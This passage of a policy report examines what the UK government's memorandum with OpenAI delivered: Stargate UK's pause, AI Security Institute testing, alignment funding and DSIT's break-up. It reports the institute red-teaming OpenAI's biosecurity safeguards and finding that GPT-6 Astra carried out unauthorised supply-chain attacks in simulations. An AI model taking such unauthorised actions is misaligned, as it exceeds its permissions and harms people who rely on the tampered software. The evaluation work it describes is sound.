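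Nseir had a point about delivery, at least for this memorandum, but his claim about businesses is more doubtful. Lagonsin reports that many executives are still working out where AI can bring reliable returns, and a manufacturer or retailer would learn little about that from a government chatbot trial. Valliance also sells its services to companies making this decision.

Others may have welcomed the news that the memorandum had led to no trials. UKTN noted that supporters of a more sovereign British approach disliked the government's apparent preference for American companies, and that OpenAI had recently faced a backlash over its partnership with the US Department of War.

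### The other companies' memoranda

By March 2026 the government had also signed AI memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere. Anthropic's had led to the most concrete work in public services, a GOV.UK assistant that is a named product for a specific service. But Anthropic had signed five months before OpenAI, and the assistant was still in development 13 months after Anthropic signed.

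Google DeepMind's memorandum was much newer. Baroness Lloyd said in a February answer on Parallel Parliament, about two months after the memorandum was published, that many of its commitments, including some unrelated to data, were still at an early stage. Narayan said in March that the company would open its first automated research laboratory in the UK during 2026. The laboratory is a substantial project, but it is for science rather than public services.

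Neither minister gave comparable details for Nvidia or Cohere. The MP who asked about deliverables had mentioned only the other three companies. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that AI runs on, so trials in government offices would be a poor test of its memorandum.

OpenAI's memorandum was therefore behind Anthropic's, but not clearly slow by comparison with the rest, since ministers had not reported a finished public service under any of the five. The FOI reply may also make OpenAI look worse than the other companies only because Valliance asked about OpenAI. DSIT might have given a similar answer about Cohere.

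### After March 2026

No trial under the memorandum has come to light since the FOI reply, including in any later FOI reply or ministerial answer. The absence of reports is harder to interpret since DSIT was broken up in July 2026, because a request about AI adoption would now have to go to the Cabinet Office.

OpenAI's products continued to spread in the public sector. In August 2026 Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, published an award notice for a time-limited evaluation of the company's tools. The evaluation covers ChatGPT Edu, the coding tool Codex and several other products, according to D3 Tenders' *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot* (2026). OpenAI and DSIT had named education technology in the memorandum, and they might have run this kind of test themselves. But Jisc is not a government department, and it was buying the evaluation for its own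 sector.

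## Data centres, security research and the closure of DSIT

DSIT defended the memorandum in March 2026 by citing Stargate UK, OpenAI's British data-centre project, and the work of the AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused Stargate UK within weeks. OpenAI's work with the institute has continued, although the best-documented part began before the memorandum.

### What OpenAI promised in Stargate UK

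Stargate is OpenAI's programme to expand the data-centre capacity used to train and run its models. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia, the chipmaker, and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. The partners planned to use Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, and Blyth in Northumberland, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Both sites are in the government's AI Growth Zone in north-east England.

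Nscale said OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number might rise to 31,000 over time, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Offtake means buying the use of capacity that another company has built, so OpenAI had agreed only to consider buying computing power.

OpenAI never disclosed how much it would spend. Reports at the time often mentioned £31 billion, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that this was the combined total for several companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The companies announced their investments alongside a UK-US government technology agreement.

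The project would have let British customers run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, which UK data residency does not provide. OpenAI intended it for public services, national security work and regulated industries such as finance.

By spring 2026, Computer Weekly had found no planning applications to expand Cobalt Park's existing data-centre capacity of about 35 megawatts, and no construction under way. The first quarter had also ended without any announcement that OpenAI had taken the 8,000 chips.

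In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the Stargate UK project (Stan, 2026). This is less damning than it sounds, because a company that rents computing power can leave site inspections to the builder. But it does suggest that the plans were at a very early stage when ministers presented them as proof of investors' confidence in Britain.

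### Why OpenAI paused the project

OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026. It said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and go ahead when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI gave no date for going ahead. The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to the company.

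Energy was a real obstacle. British industry pays more than four times as much for electricity as American industry, and The Next Web reports that a new grid connection takes three to eight years, while a data centre can be built in two. However, most of these problems already existed when OpenAI announced the project. Requests for grid connections had tripled to 125 gigawatts by June 2025, three months before the announcement. Energy costs may have risen further over the winter, but OpenAI must have known that Britain was an expensive place to run a data centre.

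The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government had wanted to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and in late March 2026 ministers retreated to a holding position that did not allow this. OpenAI paused the project about two weeks later, so the timing fits the complaint. But Stargate UK was for running models, and OpenAI can train them in other countries. The Next Web argues that a data centre in Britain could still have exposed the company to British copyright claims. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame regulation, given that the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems.

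Other observers thought the pause had more to do with OpenAI's finances. Bloomberg Law linked it to the company's efforts to limit spending before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, so it could probably have afforded the project, but companies preparing for a listing tend to avoid open-ended commitments abroad. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, called the decision "prudent positioning" and suspected that OpenAI also wanted to press ministers for clearer support.

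These explanations are compatible. A company that wants to spend less has good reason to cut first at a site where power is expensive, and OpenAI kept building data centres in the United States. The listing helps to explain why OpenAI acted in April, although this interpretation comes from outside the company, which has not confirmed it.

### Where the project stands

Some later reports treat Stargate UK as finished, but OpenAI has announced only a pause. In October 2026 an AFP story carried by BNN Bloomberg said OpenAI had withdrawn from the partnership, and Kirkwood described investment pledges linked to the UK-US agreement as abandoned. By early December 2026, no reports of a restart or formal cancellation had appeared.

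The AFP story was mainly about another project that is easily confused with this one. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) describes that project, Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, where Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had left the deal. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that the site would get no power until the 2030s. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

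Microsoft's departure from Loughton, a site that had trouble getting electricity, makes OpenAI's complaint about energy in Britain more believable. It does not count against the memorandum, because OpenAI was not the customer there.

Stargate UK is only loosely connected to the memorandum, although Computer Weekly described it as "based on" the document. The UK government published the memorandum, which does not mention the project, two months before the companies announced it. Under the infrastructure clause, OpenAI might explore a role in the Growth Zones. It explored one with named partners and sites, so it arguably fulfilled the clause before it stopped. The memorandum never committed OpenAI to building or renting a data centre, and Nscale's announcement did not add that commitment.

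### Work with the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the memorandum. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of this work. The institute's staff looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff tested them again. The two teams met about once a week through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and the August release of the GPT-5 model.

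The AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led the company to change its products, and others to improve how it enforces its rules or detects misuse. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute confirmed the collaboration in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given it the "in-depth model access" it needed.

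Kyle and Altman's memorandum came out partway through this testing, and neither account attributes any of the results to it. OpenAI attributed the work to earlier voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart. When Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of weaknesses before release, he was probably including some that the institute found in this period. The fixes are a benefit of cooperation with OpenAI, but poor evidence of what the memorandum added.

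The testing also makes it harder to tell whether the parties set up the "new technical information sharing programme" they had mentioned as a possibility, because OpenAI was already sharing a lot of technical information with the institute, including unreleased versions of its safeguards and details of how they worked. Neither organisation mentioned a new programme in its September 2025 account, and no later announcement of one has come to light. They may have set one up without announcing it, since details of safeguards could help people get around them. But the government had told the public that the partnership "will" lead OpenAI to share more information, and it has not shown that this happened.

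The AI Security Institute has continued to test OpenAI's models. In 2026 it found that GPT-5.5 was about as capable of cyber-attacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

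That publication is good evidence that the institute can still criticise a company it works with, but weaker evidence that the memorandum is working. The institute's job is to examine advanced AI, and it also tests Anthropic's models, so it would very likely have tested these OpenAI models without the memorandum.

### Money for alignment research

OpenAI's clearest new contribution since the memorandum is the £5.6 million it promised in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute runs for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at more than £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The institute awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

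The money pays for independent research, typically through grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its funding would not influence how the institute chose projects, but would allow more of them to go ahead. The institute also tests OpenAI's products, so it would have a conflict of interest if the company could direct its research.

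The memorandum lists "exploring safety research collaborations", which describes the grant fairly well, but neither the government nor OpenAI mentioned the memorandum when announcing the grant. The institute set up the fund to attract many backers, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities and public bodies also support it. OpenAI could have joined them without the memorandum.

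OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to work with the government to mitigate security risks, but the information sharing it agreed to did not include reporting security incidents. Such reporting has since become more important. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Chi Onwurah also asked Narayan what requirements existed for reporting such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. Her letter, written for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, requested a reply by 18 September.

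### The biosecurity laboratory

OpenAI made a much larger offer in October 2026, when the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The new organisation will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government and OpenAI will each contribute £100 million, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million.

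OpenAI will provide computing power, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, rather than cash. Credits can be very useful to researchers, but they probably cost OpenAI less than their stated value. They may also encourage the laboratory to build its work around the suppliers' models, the kind of dependence that critics of the memorandum had worried about. Support from several AI companies should reduce that risk.

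The laboratory appears to have no formal link to the memorandum. The Cabinet Office did not mention the agreement, and the parties had not named biosecurity in it. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the government is creating the laboratory as an independent non-profit within a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which ministers announced just before the Budget. Google DeepMind will also take part. So will Basecamp Research, a London company that was not among the five with AI memoranda in March, so a memorandum was evidently not a condition for joining.

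Earlier cooperation may still have made the deal easier. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had worked together on biological misuse since May 2025, and officials can more easily ask for help from a company they already know. Any such benefit would have come from the wider relationship, which the memorandum may have strengthened. In this deal, unlike in the memorandum, the government obtained a stated sum from OpenAI for a named organisation.

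### Who took over from DSIT

The UK government published its plans to break up DSIT on 22 July 2026, a year and a day after the memorandum. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector adoption. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

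Ministers did not explain more of the details until September. A letter from Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy gave Reynolds's business department responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and Nandy's culture department responsibility for digital skills and cyber security (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The ministers admitted that they had not yet assigned a "small number of policy areas" to a department, and some staff still did not know where they would work.

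The closure of DSIT divides responsibility for the memorandum between departments. The Prime Minister's office is now responsible for the institute and the use of AI by civil servants, while any new talks about Stargate UK would fall mainly to the business department. The adoption section is harder to assign to one department because it also covers small businesses, start-ups and skills workshops. The workshops might reasonably fall to the culture department.

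Liz Kendall took over the technology brief from Kyle in 2025, and her post ended when the department closed. Neither signed the September letter. Narayan provides the most continuity, since he answered many parliamentary questions about the memorandum and is still the AI minister. He now attends Cabinet and works in both the Prime Minister's office and the business department.

There is no known public statement on who now holds the memorandum or whether the government still considers it active. Narayan would be the natural person to ask. The memorandum was not legally binding, so the break-up of DSIT has little legal effect on it, but parts of the text are now out of date. OpenAI agreed to work on adoption and infrastructure with DSIT, which no longer exists. The security section refers to "the UK government", so it still makes sense.

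In practice, the break-up of DSIT poses more risk to public-sector adoption than to the institute's testing. The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra two months after Burnham announced the break-up, so its testing did not depend on DSIT. DSIT had run no trials under the memorandum, so the Cabinet Office inherited none.

Burnham has not said whether he wants to continue with such agreements. Kirkwood reports that before taking office he suggested he would abandon the "tech boosterism" of Keir Starmer's government, but she finds his approach since then more scattered. He has since accepted £100 million of support from OpenAI for the biosecurity laboratory, so he does not seem to object to working with the company.
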